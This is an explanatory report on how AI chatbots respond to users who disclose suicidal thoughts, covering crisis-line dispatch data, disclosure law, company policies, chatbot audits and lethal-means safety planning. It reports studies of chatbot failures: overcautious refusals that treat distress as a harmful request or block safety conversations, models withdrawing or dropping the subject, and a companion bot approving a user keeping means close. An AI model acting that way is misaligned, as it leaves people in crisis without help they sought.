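Crisis counsellors in the 988 network must ask everyone who makes contact whether they have had recent suicidal thoughts and whether they have harmed themselves that day. 988 Lifeline's guide to its policy, *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)*, defines imminent risk as a very short gap between the person's present state and actions that could lead to suicide. Counsellors may infer imminent risk when someone wants and intends to die and is able to act.

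Crisis counsellors must first try the least invasive response that could keep the person safe, such as a safety plan, a relative who can come over or a mobile crisis team. The *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) allows them to send emergency services without consent only as a last resort, when the person remains unable or unwilling to act or an attempt is under way, and requires them to do so in those cases. A supervisor must be available at all hours and must review every dispatch afterwards, ideally within 72 hours. The centre must also try to confirm that responders reached the person, for example by staying on the line until they arrive.

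Drapeau (2024), in *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?*, collected reports from 988 centres, mostly for the financial years 2020 to 2023:

| | Local centres | National backup centres |
|---|---|---|
| Calls answered | 1,968,317 | 1,155,584 |
| Calls reported as imminent risk | 66,209 | 37,924 |
| Emergency services sent with consent | 16,779 | 10,125 |
| Sent without consent | 16,402 | 7,281 |
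| Sent, but person not found | 5,578 | 2,051 |
| All dispatches, as a share of calls | 2.0% | 1.7% |

The 988 Lifeline says on its website, in *Does Vibrant use police intervention for callers, texters and chatters*, that over half of dispatches are made with consent. On Drapeau's figures, this is true only if the people whom responders couldn't find are left out. Of all 58,216 dispatches, 46 per cent had consent, 41 per cent did not, and in the other 13 per cent nobody found the person. A company working from an IP address would do much worse than the trained counsellors in these cases, who could ask the person for an address.

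Whether police arrive also depends on which centre answers the call. In a 2007 sample of four centres cited by Drapeau, one centre sent emergency services for 0.5 per cent of calls and another for 8.5 per cent. The callers may have differed, but a seventeenfold gap suggests that the centres applied different standards. If chatbot companies each wrote their own rules, their rates would probably differ at least as much.

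### Evidence on benefit and harm

These figures count dispatches and don't show how many lives the dispatches saved. The case for sending help is clearest when an attempt is under way, because the person may need medical treatment within minutes. Drapeau describes a study by Mishara and colleagues in which researchers listened to crisis calls and counted 33 attempts in progress. Counsellors sent emergency services to only six. That poor record led to a policy that required action, the predecessor of the first 988-era guidelines.

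In a later study by Gould and colleagues, counsellors judged that talking had reduced the danger enough to make a rescue unnecessary in 192 (39 per cent) of the 491 calls they considered imminent risk. The counsellors were rating their own calls, so the true share may be lower. Even so, a service that dispatched at the first sign of imminent risk would send police to many people who could have stayed safe without them.

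There is less doubt that dispatch can do harm. 988 Lifeline accepts that contact with emergency services can be "traumatic and dangerous" for some people, and in a 2024 statement on police involvement it acknowledges the "questionable efficacy" of a police response to suicide risk. Drapeau cites a 2023 poll of 5,052 American adults in which 41 per cent worried that using 988 would bring the police and 40 per cent that it would lead to a forced hospital stay. Saltz and Leibowicz note that the danger is greater for minorities who face more police violence. Nobody has measured how many people avoid crisis lines because they fear dispatch, so it is hard to weigh that harm against the lives that dispatch may save.

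### What the law allows companies to disclose

In the United States, the Stored Communications Act restricts what companies that carry or store the public's communications may disclose. An emergency exception (18 U.S.C. § 2702) lets a company give a government body the relevant messages and account records if the company believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. The danger can be to anyone, including the user.

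The exception permits disclosure but doesn't require it. It also covers only disclosures to government bodies, so a company could use it to give a conversation to a public 911 centre but not to a private crisis line. For that, the company would normally need the user's consent. Whether the Act covers chatbot conversations is unsettled, since Congress wrote it in 1986 with services such as email in mind. If it doesn't, the company's privacy policy and state law matter more.

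British law requires more justification. The UK General Data Protection Regulation lets a company share personal data when necessary to protect someone's life. Information about a user's suicidal thoughts very likely counts as health data, which needs an additional legal ground. One such ground also concerns protecting life, but it applies only if the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting. It would cover an unconscious user, but it is less clear that it would cover one who is awake and refuses consent.

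The Data Protection Act 2018 also lets companies use personal data to safeguard children and adults at risk. They can do this without consent if asking for it would undermine the protection, but an adult qualifies only if they have care needs that leave them unable to protect themselves. A British company with good reason to think a user was dying could probably call an ambulance lawfully, but it would have a weaker case for reporting every user who described a suicide plan.

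### What the companies do

As of February 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no AI company that referred self-harm cases to the police. The companies differ in what they do instead:

| Company | Adults | Minors |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Said in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to police, for privacy reasons; may refer threats to others | Said in September 2025 that it would try parents first, then the authorities if harm was imminent |
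| Anthropic | Shows a crisis banner; no known referral to authorities | Does not allow users under 18 |
| Google | Directs users to crisis resources; no known referral | Offers parental controls; no known referral |
| Meta | No known referral from its chatbot | Alerts supervising parents; no known referral from its chatbot |

OpenAI may report danger to others but treats danger to the user as more private. For the most serious cases of self-harm, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes directing the person to seek emergency help, so the user still has to contact emergency services.

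The policy for minors is less clear. In September 2025, ConsumerAffairs' *ChatGPT may alert authorities when it detects suicidal thoughts in minors* quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying it "may be reasonable" to notify the authorities when parents can't be reached. Dexerto's *ChatGPT will now contact police if it detects “imminent harm” from user* reported a firmer commitment to contact the authorities if harm was imminent, though its headline left out that this applied only to users known or suspected to be under 18. Five months later, Saltz and Leibowicz found no such referrals, so it is uncertain whether OpenAI has put the plan into practice. OpenAI should say publicly whether it has, because a teenager deciding what to tell ChatGPT has a strong interest in knowing.

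### What age prediction can settle

OpenAI estimates users' ages from how they use ChatGPT and, according to Dexerto, treats anyone whose age is unclear as a teenager. This is a reasonable way to decide what content to show, because an adult who gets the teenage version by mistake loses some features and can object.

A system's estimate of a user's age is a weak basis for deciding whom to notify. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 users at risk are under 18, and the system classifies 90 per cent of each age group correctly. It would flag 90 minors and 90 adults, so half of the people it treated as minors would be adults. It would also miss ten minors. Treating users as minors when their age is in doubt would catch some of those ten but misclassify more adults.

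A company that correctly predicts a user is 15 may still have no way to reach a parent. A linked family account would provide a parent's name and phone number, and is better evidence of the user's age than their writing style. Without one, the company can only call the authorities, and has no address to give them. Checking identity documents would establish the user's name and age but not their current location, and would drive away people who value anonymity. Anthropic's ban on users under 18 leaves a similar gap, because a teenager who has lied about their age is unlikely to have a parent on file.

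### Should companies be able to send help?

Clinicians must sometimes break confidentiality to protect a patient, and Saltz and Leibowicz ask whether AI companies should do the same. The strongest argument is that suicidal people are usually ambivalent about dying. 988 Lifeline points to research suggesting that this ambivalence lasts until the crisis passes or the person dies, and regards a call to a suicide prevention service as a sign of it. Contact with a chatbot is a less reliable sign, since a user who mentions suicide while asking for help with an essay hasn't contacted a rescue service. But if a human reviewer reads that an attempt is under way and has the person's address, it is hard to justify only showing a telephone number.

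Critics object to sending emergency help without the person's consent, even when trained counsellors make the decision. Trans Lifeline, drawing on a survey and interviews with people who had used crisis lines, calls for an end to all such interventions and for more investment in consent-based care. Jess Stohlmann-Rainey, a former crisis line director, told Mad in America that 988's revised policy dropped the term "active rescue" but was in practice "not that different" from the old one. A chatbot company would have the same power to send help, but with less information and training, and without hearing the person's voice.

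The objection is stronger at ChatGPT's scale. If a company sent emergency services to 2 per cent of the 1.35 million ChatGPT users with signs of planning or intent, which is the share of 988 calls that lead to a dispatch, it would make 27,000 dispatches a week. If the prospect of a police visit led one in ten of those users to stop mentioning suicide, 135,000 people would lose whatever help the chatbot might have given them. Both numbers are only illustrations, but the people who stopped mentioning suicide could easily outnumber those who were sent help.

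Each 988 centre has to seek a formal relationship with its nearest 911 centre. An AI company would need working contacts at emergency services in every country where it has users, because a reviewer in San Francisco who dials 911 reaches a San Francisco dispatcher.

It seems defensible to let a trained reviewer call for help, but only when an attempt appears to be under way, the user has given a location in that conversation, and the chatbot has failed to get them to call for themselves. The company would need to keep a supervisor on duty, review every dispatch afterwards and clearly notify users of the policy beforehand. Automatic dispatch, or dispatch based on an IP address, would send responders to the wrong places and frighten people away from disclosing suicidal thoughts. Companies could also let adults record an address in advance and choose whether anyone may use it in an emergency.

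## When the user declines outside help

The question of sending emergency help without consent arises only in the rare case where a user may be dying. Far more often, a user who has disclosed suicidal thoughts is in no immediate danger and declines the crisis number. Clinicians regularly get the same response, and the SPI includes a way to handle it that chatbots rarely follow.

### Refusal in the clinic

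The figures behind "assess and refer" showed that many suicidal patients refuse outpatient treatment or soon drop out. *Treatment Engagement* (Lizardi and Stanley, 2010) cites an old finding that 73 per cent of those who start treatment after a suicide attempt leave it within a year. The more recent *Community Aftercare Linkage and Acute Clinical Outcomes* still warns hospitals not to assume that a patient who agrees to support will continue to receive it.

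People tend to be less willing to seek help the worse their symptoms are, a pattern psychologists call help negation. A chatbot therefore can't take a refusal as a sign that the user is all right. Shame is one likely reason people refuse help. In *Predictors of not wanting to seek help or information for suicide thoughts*, people who said they would tell nobody if they had depression were more likely to want no help with suicidal thoughts, as were people who would not feel comfortable deciding to seek professional help. Some of them may also have asked for help before and not received it.

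Asking about the reason for declining seems to help, though the evidence is thin. In one study that Lizardi and Stanley review, nurses visited patients who had missed their appointments, asked why, and asked what they needed. Attendance improved significantly. In another, interviewers telephoned patients four and eight months after discharge and encouraged them to attend, but this had no effect. The calls came late, and nobody recorded what the nurses did, so the comparison is only suggestive. A third study combined problem-solving calls with a promise from adolescents to attend, and the improvement was not statistically significant.

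Stanley and Brown treat a refusal as a problem with one entry on the plan. As with the other steps, the clinician asks what stands in the way, tries to remove it, and if that fails, looks for a contact the patient would use. Someone who rejects a crisis line may still be willing to call a cousin or sit in a coffee shop, so planning can continue unless the patient is at imminent risk.

### Ten refusals in a row

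In an October 2026 paper, *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues tested how 17 chatbots from eight companies respond when a user declines outside help. Each chatbot went through 150 scripted conversations, 2,550 in all. The simulated user began by disclosing suicidal thoughts, ranging from a passive wish to be dead to a stated intent to act. If the chatbot recommended any person or service outside the chat, the user declined, for example by saying "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you".

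The user refused again only when the chatbot recommended help again, up to ten times. The user then asked to talk about something else and sent ten lines about medieval history. The main measure, persistence, was the number of refusals after which the chatbot still recommended outside help.

Every chatbot initially recommended help, nearly always by naming a specific service in its first reply, but they differed in how often they repeated the recommendation after the user refused. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average persistence of 0.01, repeating the recommendation after a refusal only once or twice in 150 conversations. Gemini 3.7 Flash averaged 9.94. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped recommending help at the first refusal in at least half of their conversations. Across all chatbots, 27 per cent of conversations still included a recommendation after the tenth refusal.

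Nepal and colleagues also compared five pairs of older and newer model versions, and the newer version persisted less in every pair. The average fell by about half in OpenAI's two pairs. The older Claude models were already close to zero, so their declines were tiny. The data don't show why persistence fell.

How long chatbots persisted in suggesting outside help depended much more on which chatbot the user was talking to than on how much danger the user seemed to be in. When the user had stated an intent to act, chatbots kept suggesting it through only 1.26 more refusals than when the user had expressed a passive wish to be dead. They were, however, more likely to bring up outside help again after the change of subject, doing so in 68 per cent of conversations compared with 40 per cent.

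### Why a high score is not a good score

A chatbot can earn a high persistence score by repeating the same advice ten times. The other measures give a fuller picture:

| Chatbot | Still recommending help after ten refusals | Replies to refusals that asked about safety | Replies to refusals that asked about barriers | Recommended help again after the change of subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.3% | 2.0% | 2.1% | 99.3% |
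| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.0% | 97.0% | 1.6% | 89.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 20.7% | 99.2% | 0.0% | 54.7% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.0% | 79.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.0% | 83.5% | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 76.0% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash hardly ever asked whether the user was safe. Claude Opus 5.5 immediately stopped recommending outside help, but it asked about safety every time and usually suggested outside help again later. DeepSeek V4 Pro dropped the subject and almost never raised it again, which is harder to defend.

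None of the chatbots did much of what a clinician using the SPI would do. Of the 8,818 replies that urged the user to seek outside help, only 173 (2.0 per cent) asked what was stopping the user. Counting replies slightly understates the performance of a chatbot that asks once and then moves on, since one question in ten replies gives a rate of 10 per cent. But Gemini 3.7 Flash asked in only about 31 of its 1,491 replies to refusals, so at most a fifth of its conversations included the question.

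The persistence score could even penalise the SPI's approach. Suppose a chatbot responds to the first refusal by asking what puts the user off, and waits for the answer before suggesting anything else. If that reply contains no recommendation, the chatbot scores zero and the script moves on to medieval history, leaving the question unanswered. A better test would use simulated users who have a reason for refusing, reveal it if asked, and accept help if the chatbot addresses that reason.

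The scripted user also never softened or changed their mind, though real people do. Nepal and colleagues tested the models without the instructions and safety features that companies add to their apps, so app users might see a crisis banner that did not appear in the audit. A language model coded the replies, and one person checked 100 of them. The coding was least certain on whether a chatbot presented itself as the user's support. The main coding model found this in 35 per cent of a sample of 200 replies, while three other models put it between 15 and 28 per cent.

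The audit involved no human users, so it can't show which behaviour leads more people to get help. Nepal and colleagues accept that no single reply to a refusal is correct, but they think dropping the subject after one is hard to justify. That seems right if the chatbot drops it for good, but not if it only pauses to find out why the user refused.

### A model that withdrew

A chatbot can also disengage from the user. Judd and colleagues asked 43 therapists and trainees to play five fictional clients in conversations with OLMo-2-32b, an open model released in 2025. Each client made seven statements, each disclosing a new risk factor, such as hopelessness or a past suicide attempt. The therapists then coded the model's 829 replies.

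The model's replies almost always expressed empathy and encouraged the client to seek support, but only 14 per cent invited the client to keep talking. These invitations became less common as the conversation went on. When the client's latest disclosure was past self-injury without suicidal intent, the estimated chance of an invitation fell from about 5 per cent on the first turn to 0.8 per cent on the seventh. Over the same turns, the replies became more likely to acknowledge the risk, so a user could feel understood and then turned away.

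Judd and colleagues attribute the withdrawal to the growing number of risk factors, but every turn added exactly one, so the design can't separate the effect of risk from that of conversation length. The model might also have issued fewer invitations after seven turns on a harmless topic such as gardening. The study also tested only one fairly old model. In the 2026 audit, most chatbots offered to continue the conversation in at least 82 per cent of their replies to refusals. The exceptions were the three that redirected users most persistently, and Gemini 3.7 Flash offered in fewer than 1 per cent. Withdrawal may now be mainly a problem with chatbots that keep redirecting users.

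*Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), based on surveys and interviews with users and mental health professionals, recommends telling people in advance what a chatbot will refuse to do and continuing to support them after it refuses.

### Can safety training do harm?

*AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) argues that training models to be safe can make them worse at therapy. The main test used prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress in which the patient deliberately relives a memory with a therapist. Distress is part of the treatment, so calming the patient too early can interrupt it. Four models responded to 250 scenarios, and three other models judged the replies.

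The judges flagged 274 cases in which a model inserted crisis lines or emergency services where they didn't belong. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite accounted for 139 of these and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for two. In one scenario, a patient was recalling a hostage situation, and Gemini told them to follow the instructions of the authorities at the scene.

These are real mistakes, but they are weak evidence about what to do when someone discloses suicidal thoughts. A patient in exposure therapy has a therapist in the room, and most chatbot users don't. The sharpest drop in performance came from only six scenarios labelled as imminent risk, and the hostage memory was one of them. The paper gives two scores for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on those six, 0.72 in one table and 0.33 in another. No human clinician judged the replies. Suhas and colleagues also did not compare the same model with and without safety training,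 so they can't show that the training caused the errors.

A second test involved exercises in challenging unhelpful thoughts. When the client also mentioned thoughts of self-harm, Sonnet often completed the exercise and then asked about safety. Suhas and colleagues count this as interference, but many clinicians would call it good practice, and it is much closer to what the SPI requires than ignoring the remark. Their narrower, more useful argument is that a chatbot should work out what is happening before it gives a crisis number, and that giving one more often doesn't always make the user safer.

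### What people in a crisis did next

*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) collects accounts from 53 American adults who had turned to a chatbot in a mental health crisis. About a third had nobody available, a third feared being judged, and a quarter did not want to burden anyone. In 40 per cent of cases, the crisis had begun with a painful event in a relationship. One person wrote that her only support was the boyfriend she was having problems with. If a chatbot tells someone like her to contact "someone you trust", it may be directing her to the person she is in conflict with.

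Afterwards, 60 per cent took what Ajmani and colleagues regard as a positive step:

| What people did after the chat | Share |
|---|---|
| Used a coping skill the chatbot had suggested | 22% |
| Sought professional care | 20% |
| Talked to a friend, relative or other peer | 18% |
| Went to sleep | 16% |
| Called a helpline | 0% |

One participant said the chatbot had kept them going until they could ring their therapist in the morning. Another grew frustrated because it "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", and eventually went to bed. The contrast suggests that people who won't call a stranger may still contact someone they know.

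The survey can't show that the chatbots caused these steps. Mental Health America, an advocacy group, recruited the participants through its website and newsletter, and 79 per cent were satisfied with the chat they described. People whose chats had ended badly may have been less likely to volunteer, and the survey couldn't include anyone who had died. Only four participants said they had turned to the chatbot while actively suicidal, so the results apply more to distress in general than to suicidal crises.

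### Redirect, stay or lead towards others

Some clinicians and researchers want a chatbot to keep directing the user to outside help. Pichowicz, who tested the 29 chatbots, thinks it should say plainly that it can't help. The best reason to keep redirecting the user is that a chatbot can do nothing if the user stops typing, while a person can come round or call an ambulance. A user who refuses help may also accept it minutes later. But repeating a recommendation doesn't address the user's reason for refusing it, and a frustrated user can close the app.

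Others, including Jacobson, who led the development of Therabot, would have the chatbot stay and offer support. At two in the morning the chatbot may be the only help the user will accept, and many crises pass if the person gets through the next hour. Judd and colleagues cite research in clinical settings suggesting that asking about suicide doesn't put the idea in people's heads and may reduce suicidal thoughts. The danger is that the chatbot becomes a substitute for other people. Sophie Rottenberg confided in ChatGPT for months while those closest to her did not know how ill she was.

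*From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a role between these two, modelled on community helpers, or gatekeepers. These are teachers, religious leaders and other non-clinicians trained to notice a crisis and lead the person towards help. Question, Persuade, Refer, a common form of this training, teaches people to ask directly about suicide, persuade the person to accept help, and connect them with it. Persuading includes finding out what keeps the person from accepting help.

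Under this model, a chatbot would keep talking with the user while helping them find a realistic next step. It might help them write a safety plan or practise a call to a crisis line. It would be open about its limits and recommend emergency care when necessary, even if the user objected. Kaveladze and colleagues think many current chatbots give standard referrals partly to protect their makers from liability.

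This approach is attractive because it keeps the user in the conversation while still aiming to connect them with outside help. However, Kaveladze and colleagues report no results showing that it gets more people into care, and Nepal and colleagues note that programmes to encourage help-seeking have, on average, improved attitudes but not behaviour. Some of the people who proposed the approach also have an interest in it, since several have worked for Microsoft, which makes a chatbot, and two work for LivingWorks, which provides suicide prevention training.

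Even so, the community helper is the best of the three models for most users, because it is the only one that deals with the reason for the refusal. It is also the closest to the SPI. If the user may act on suicidal thoughts soon, the chatbot should focus much more on redirection and urge emergency help in every reply, while still asking what is stopping them from getting it.

### Working through a refusal

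The right response depends on the reason. These suggestions apply the SPI's approach to some common ones:

| Reason for refusing | What the chatbot could do |
|---|---|
| "I'd be a burden" | Ask what the user would want a friend in the same state to do, then suggest asking for company before disclosing anything |
| "They'd judge me" | Offer an anonymous text line and help with the first sentence |
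| The usual confidant is part of the crisis | Ask who else has been kind lately |
| "I tried that and it was awful" | Ask what happened, then look for a different kind of help |
| "It won't fix anything" | Agree that a call won't solve the underlying problem, and ask whether it might make tonight easier |

Suppose a trainee teacher tells a chatbot late on a Sunday that she has been having thoughts of suicide. She has no plan and says she can stay safe tonight. When the chatbot gives her a crisis line number, she says she would rather keep talking to the chatbot.

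The chatbot agrees to carry on and asks what puts her off the crisis line. She says that a friend once called one and the police came. The chatbot explains honestly when that happens, but she still doesn't want to call. The chatbot then asks who she likes to see after a bad week, rather than giving the number again. She names her sister, but thinks her sister has enough to cope with because she has a new baby.

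In the safety plan, seeing her sister for company is Step 3, which comes before telling her sister about the suicidal thoughts in Step 4. The chatbot asks whether a visit for company would feel easier, and they write a text together: "Rough week. Can I come round tomorrow and hold the baby?" She rates her chance of sending it at 8 out of 10, and sends it.

The chatbot then checks again that she can stay safe. It tells her that if she starts to feel she might act, it will urge her to get emergency help even though she has turned down the crisis line. When she changes the subject to Monday's lessons, it helps her with them. Before she goes, it asks how she is feeling and whether her sister has replied.

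This conversation would probably score zero for persistence in the audit, because the chatbot's first reply after the refusal asked a question and didn't recommend anyone to contact. Yet the user has arranged to see someone the next day, which she might not have done if the chatbot had repeated the number ten times.

Nobody has tested whether answering refusals this way works better than repeating the referral. Her sister might not reply, or the visit might go badly. Researchers could randomly assign users who decline a first referral to one approach or the other, then ask them a few days later whether they had contacted anyone. They would also need to measure self-harm, since the trial of online skills training showed that well-meant support can be followed by more self-harm.

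## Limiting access to lethal means

Step 6 of the safety plan is to make the home safer before the next crisis, and a user who won't call anyone may still agree to it. Chatbots are poorly suited to this step because somebody has to move or lock things away in a home the chatbot can't see. The step also involves discussing ways of dying, a subject developers train their models to avoid.

### How clinicians handle the step

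Lethal means are easier to discuss once the patient's other options are written down. The clinician asks which means the patient has access to and might use, then how the two of them could limit that access. Stanley and Brown have clinicians do this even when the patient has no specific plan for suicide.

Clinicians also ask every patient about firearms, including those who have never thought of using one, because patients can switch methods and an attempt with a firearm leaves little chance of rescue. *Reducing Firearm Access for Suicide Prevention* (Richards, Kuo and colleagues, 2024) reports that about a third of Americans own a firearm and that firearms account for roughly half of the country's suicide deaths.

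Patients can hand over less dangerous items themselves while they are calm, for example by asking a relative to look after medication. Stanley and Brown want a relative, a close friend or the police to store the most dangerous items, because fetching one would bring the patient into direct contact with it, which could increase the risk. If the patient refuses to let the item leave the house, the clinician can settle for a smaller step, such as a lock with the key kept elsewhere.

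The plan can also state how long the arrangement will last, such as two weeks or a month. A time limit makes the request easier to accept because the patient is only lending the item. One patient told Richards and colleagues that clinicians should reassure firearm owners that they won't lose their guns for good because of a difficult period. The end date should prompt a conversation about whether it is safe to return the item. If the patient is having a bad week then, the helper should keep it longer.

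The divorced father's plan was less complete than this. It limited the medication at home and ruled out alcohol, but didn't name anyone to remove what was already there or set a date for doing it.

### Whether limiting access saves lives

The best evidence comes from measures that affect whole populations. *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction* (Steeg, Ledden and colleagues, 2025) brought together 20 systematic reviews covering 179 studies. Bans on highly hazardous pesticides had some of the clearest effects. In the better studies, pesticide suicides fell by about 28 to 61 per cent, and suicides by all methods by 7 to 45 per cent. Physical barriers at frequently used locations also greatly reduced deaths there. The evidence on firearm laws was weaker, with small effects and serious problems in the study designs. Steeg and colleagues rated 12 of the 20 reviews "critically low" in quality,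 and most of the underlying studies were observational.

Some people who can't use one method will use another, which is the usual objection to limiting access. When countries made household gas less toxic, suicides by other methods rose in eight of the 13 countries studied. But many suicidal crises pass quickly, so a delay can be enough, and a person who switches may survive the attempt. The best reply to the objection is that total suicides fell after pesticide bans.

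*Impact of interventions at frequently used suicide locations*, a 2025 meta-analysis, also found little sign of wholesale substitution. After restrictions at such locations, suicides by the same method fell by 23 per cent, while those by other methods showed no clear rise (rate ratio 1.04, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.90 to 1.22). Suicides overall did not clearly change either (0.97, 0.83 to 1.14), but this is hard to interpret because a single location probably accounts for too few deaths to change a regional total much.

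Unlike a pesticide ban, Step 6 depends on the cooperation of the person at risk. Anestis, Paruk and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Lethal Means Counseling on Openness to Out‐of‐Home Firearm Storage*, acknowledge that no data clearly show that voluntarily removing a firearm from the home prevents suicide. They think it probably helps, because studies suggest that court-ordered removal can save lives.

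Locking a firearm at home may not be enough to protect adults from suicide. Miller, Wertz and colleagues (2025), in *Firearm Storage and Firearm Suicide*, studied 725 people who had died by suicide. When all the firearms in the home were locked, those aged 15 to 20 were much less likely to have died by firearm, but adults were not. A likely explanation is that parents hold the key, so a lock can keep a teenager from the firearm but not its adult owner. The study included only people who had died, so it could not count anyone a lock had saved.

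For an adult user, a chatbot should therefore suggest storage outside the home first, and having someone else hold the key second. When the user is a teenager, the adults in the home need the advice. The alerts that OpenAI and Meta send to parents would be a good place for it.

### Decision aids for safer storage

The closest tested precedent for a chatbot is Lock to Live, a website that helps suicidal adults choose how to store firearms and medication. It explains why storage matters, asks about preferences such as cost, and sets out options inside and outside the home. The user can then print the choices.

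*An Interactive Web-Based Lethal Means Safety Decision Aid for Suicidal Adults* (Betz, Knoepke and colleagues, 2020) reports a test of the aid with 49 patients in four Colorado emergency departments. All 33 people assigned to the website completed it, in a median of six minutes, and 31 used it without a clinician or relative present. Almost all said they would recommend it to someone in the same situation.

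It is unclear whether the Lock to Live website changed what people did at home. Only 14 participants reported having firearms both at the start and at follow-up. Four of the seven who had used Lock to Live had moved to safer storage, compared with one of the seven in the control group. That difference could easily be due to chance. Although people evidently liked the site, those who had just used it rated their likelihood of changing how they stored firearms at 3.5 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.2 in the control group.

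Richards and colleagues studied the site's introduction at Kaiser Permanente Washington, a large health system. Of 2,739 patients who had a safety plan and had recently reported suicidal planning or intent, 745 (27 per cent) had a plan that included Lock to Live. Use by mental health clinicians rose from under 1 per cent to 48 per cent over two years. Richards and colleagues think the most effective change was building the link into Step 6 of the electronic template, so that clinicians no longer had to add it themselves. A chatbot developer can do the same by making Step 6 a standard part of the planning sequence.

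These figures count plans that included a link, not patients who opened it or changed anything at home. Patients interviewed before the rollout also wanted to hear about the site from a caring clinician they trusted, a role a chatbot can't fill. Boggs, Quintana and colleagues (2022), in *“Lock to Live” for firearm and medication safety*, instead sent the link by email, text, letter or portal message to patients who had reported suicidal thoughts at an outpatient visit.

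A short conversation can make people more open to letting someone they trust keep their firearm during a period of distress. Anestis and colleagues analysed a trial with 232 members of the Mississippi National Guard who had firearms at home. Half had a 15-minute discussion of firearm storage, and the others talked about subjects such as sleep and stress. Among those who had been completely unwilling to hand over their firearm in this way, 13 of 23 were at least somewhat open to it after the storage discussion, compared with 5 of 24 in the control group. Six months later the figures were 11 of 18 and 9 of 22, and the difference was no longer significant.

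Patients who are open to limiting their access to lethal means may still not do it. *Development of an intervention to incentivize secure firearm storage among veterans* notes that many patients don't change how they store firearms after counselling, and describes a programme that will offer them money and a social incentive to do so. A chatbot shouldn't treat Step 6 as complete just because a user says "yes, I'll do that".

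### What tests of chatbots show

No published test appears to follow a chatbot through the whole of Step 6. The closest evidence is in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, which recorded how often chatbots advised the simulated user to get away from dangerous items, lock them up or give them to someone else. The rates across the 17 chatbots ran from 0 per cent of replies to refusals for Grok 4.7 to 97 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna. Five model lines had an older and a newer version in the test:

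| Model line | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Luna (5.6 and 6) | 97.3% | 83.2% |
| GPT Sol (5.6 and 6) | 94.8% | 64.7% |
| Claude Opus (5 and 5.5) | 13.6% | 28.9% |
| Claude Sonnet (5 and 5.5) | 2.3% | 14.0% |
| Gemini Flash (3.7 and 3.8) | 3.8% | 6.3% |

OpenAI's newer models gave this advice less often than their predecessors, while the newer Claude and Gemini models gave it more often. OpenAI's models still gave it far more often than the others, so the gap probably reflects how each company trains its models rather than a general limit on what a chatbot can discuss.

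A chatbot can have a high rate without handling the step well. A reply counts if one sentence tells the user to put something out of reach, even if the chatbot never asks who could take it or for how long. The measure also does not distinguish between a user fetching a dangerous item and a helper collecting it, which is the distinction Stanley and Brown care about most. Nepal and colleagues did not check the replies for harmful information about methods.

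Other tests cover the step even less. None of the five ratings in VERA-MH, the test by Belli and colleagues, is specifically about access to means. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) describes a much worse failure, in which a simulated user told a companion chatbot that they were keeping means close at hand. The chatbot responded with warmth and approval, which is the opposite of Step 6, and gave no crisis resource in 20 turns. This is one conversation, chosen as a case study.

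### The conflict with safety rules

Developers have good reason to stop chatbots from giving out information about suicide methods. But a rule that blocks the whole subject, whatever the user is asking for, will also block Step 6. Suppose a user writes that there is something at home she has thought of using and that she wants it gone. If the chatbot replies that it can't discuss this and gives a crisis number, it has turned down a request for help staying safe. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that cutting off a conversation with someone in crisis may itself be harmful.

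To study why models turn such users away, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and Refusal*, gave eight models social media posts that disclosed suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, failed to engage with 21 to 28 per cent of the posts, depending on the dataset, while most of the other models rarely refused. These refusals seemed to involve the same internal mechanism as refusals of harmful requests. A model may therefore be treating a person's distress as an attempt to obtain something dangerous.

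When Goel and colleagues told the models that a post expressed suicidal thoughts, the models engaged more, but their replies were not reliably safer. Instructions developed with clinicians reduced both refusals and risky replies. The study used another language model to score the replies and didn't test conversations about access to means, but it suggests that developers should tell a model how to have these conversations instead of simply permitting them.

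In an open conversation, someone could pretend to want to make their home safe to find out which things in it are the most dangerous. A sincere user might ask the same question, so the chatbot can't rely on judging the motive.

A chatbot can help a user work through Step 6 of the safety plan without describing, comparing or ranking methods. The agreement needs to settle who will take the items, when, where they will go and for how long. Developers could therefore block information about methods in replies to all users, while letting the chatbot ask about access and help with storage. If a user keeps asking for comparisons, the chatbot should decline, check whether the user is safe now, and return to discussing who could help.

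A chatbot that doesn't ask what the item is can't tell whether the user could safely handle it. The simplest solution is to suggest that someone else collect everything. Medication the user needs is an exception because stopping it could do harm. In that case, the chatbot should suggest asking a pharmacist or doctor about keeping less at home. The chatbot should still ask about firearms by name, as a clinician would.

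### Making the agreement

Suppose the football fan from the earlier example reaches Step 6 on a calm evening. The chatbot asks whether there is anything at home he has thought of using to harm himself. He says there is, and the chatbot doesn't ask for details. It asks separately about firearms, and he has none. If he had said that he was holding something or might act tonight, the chatbot would have urged him to leave it behind, go where other people are and call emergency services.

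The chatbot then asks who could look after the items. Sam is still only for talking about football, so he chooses his brother, who lives nearby and stayed calm during an earlier crisis. They draft a message:

> I've been having thoughts of suicide, and I'd feel safer with a few things out of the flat. Could you come on Saturday, collect them yourself and keep them until 9 January? Please talk to me before you bring anything back.

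The message includes the reason because a helper who doesn't know it might return everything the first time the user asks. It leaves out the items, which the user can name by phone. Once his brother agrees, the chatbot adds the arrangement and the date to the plan.

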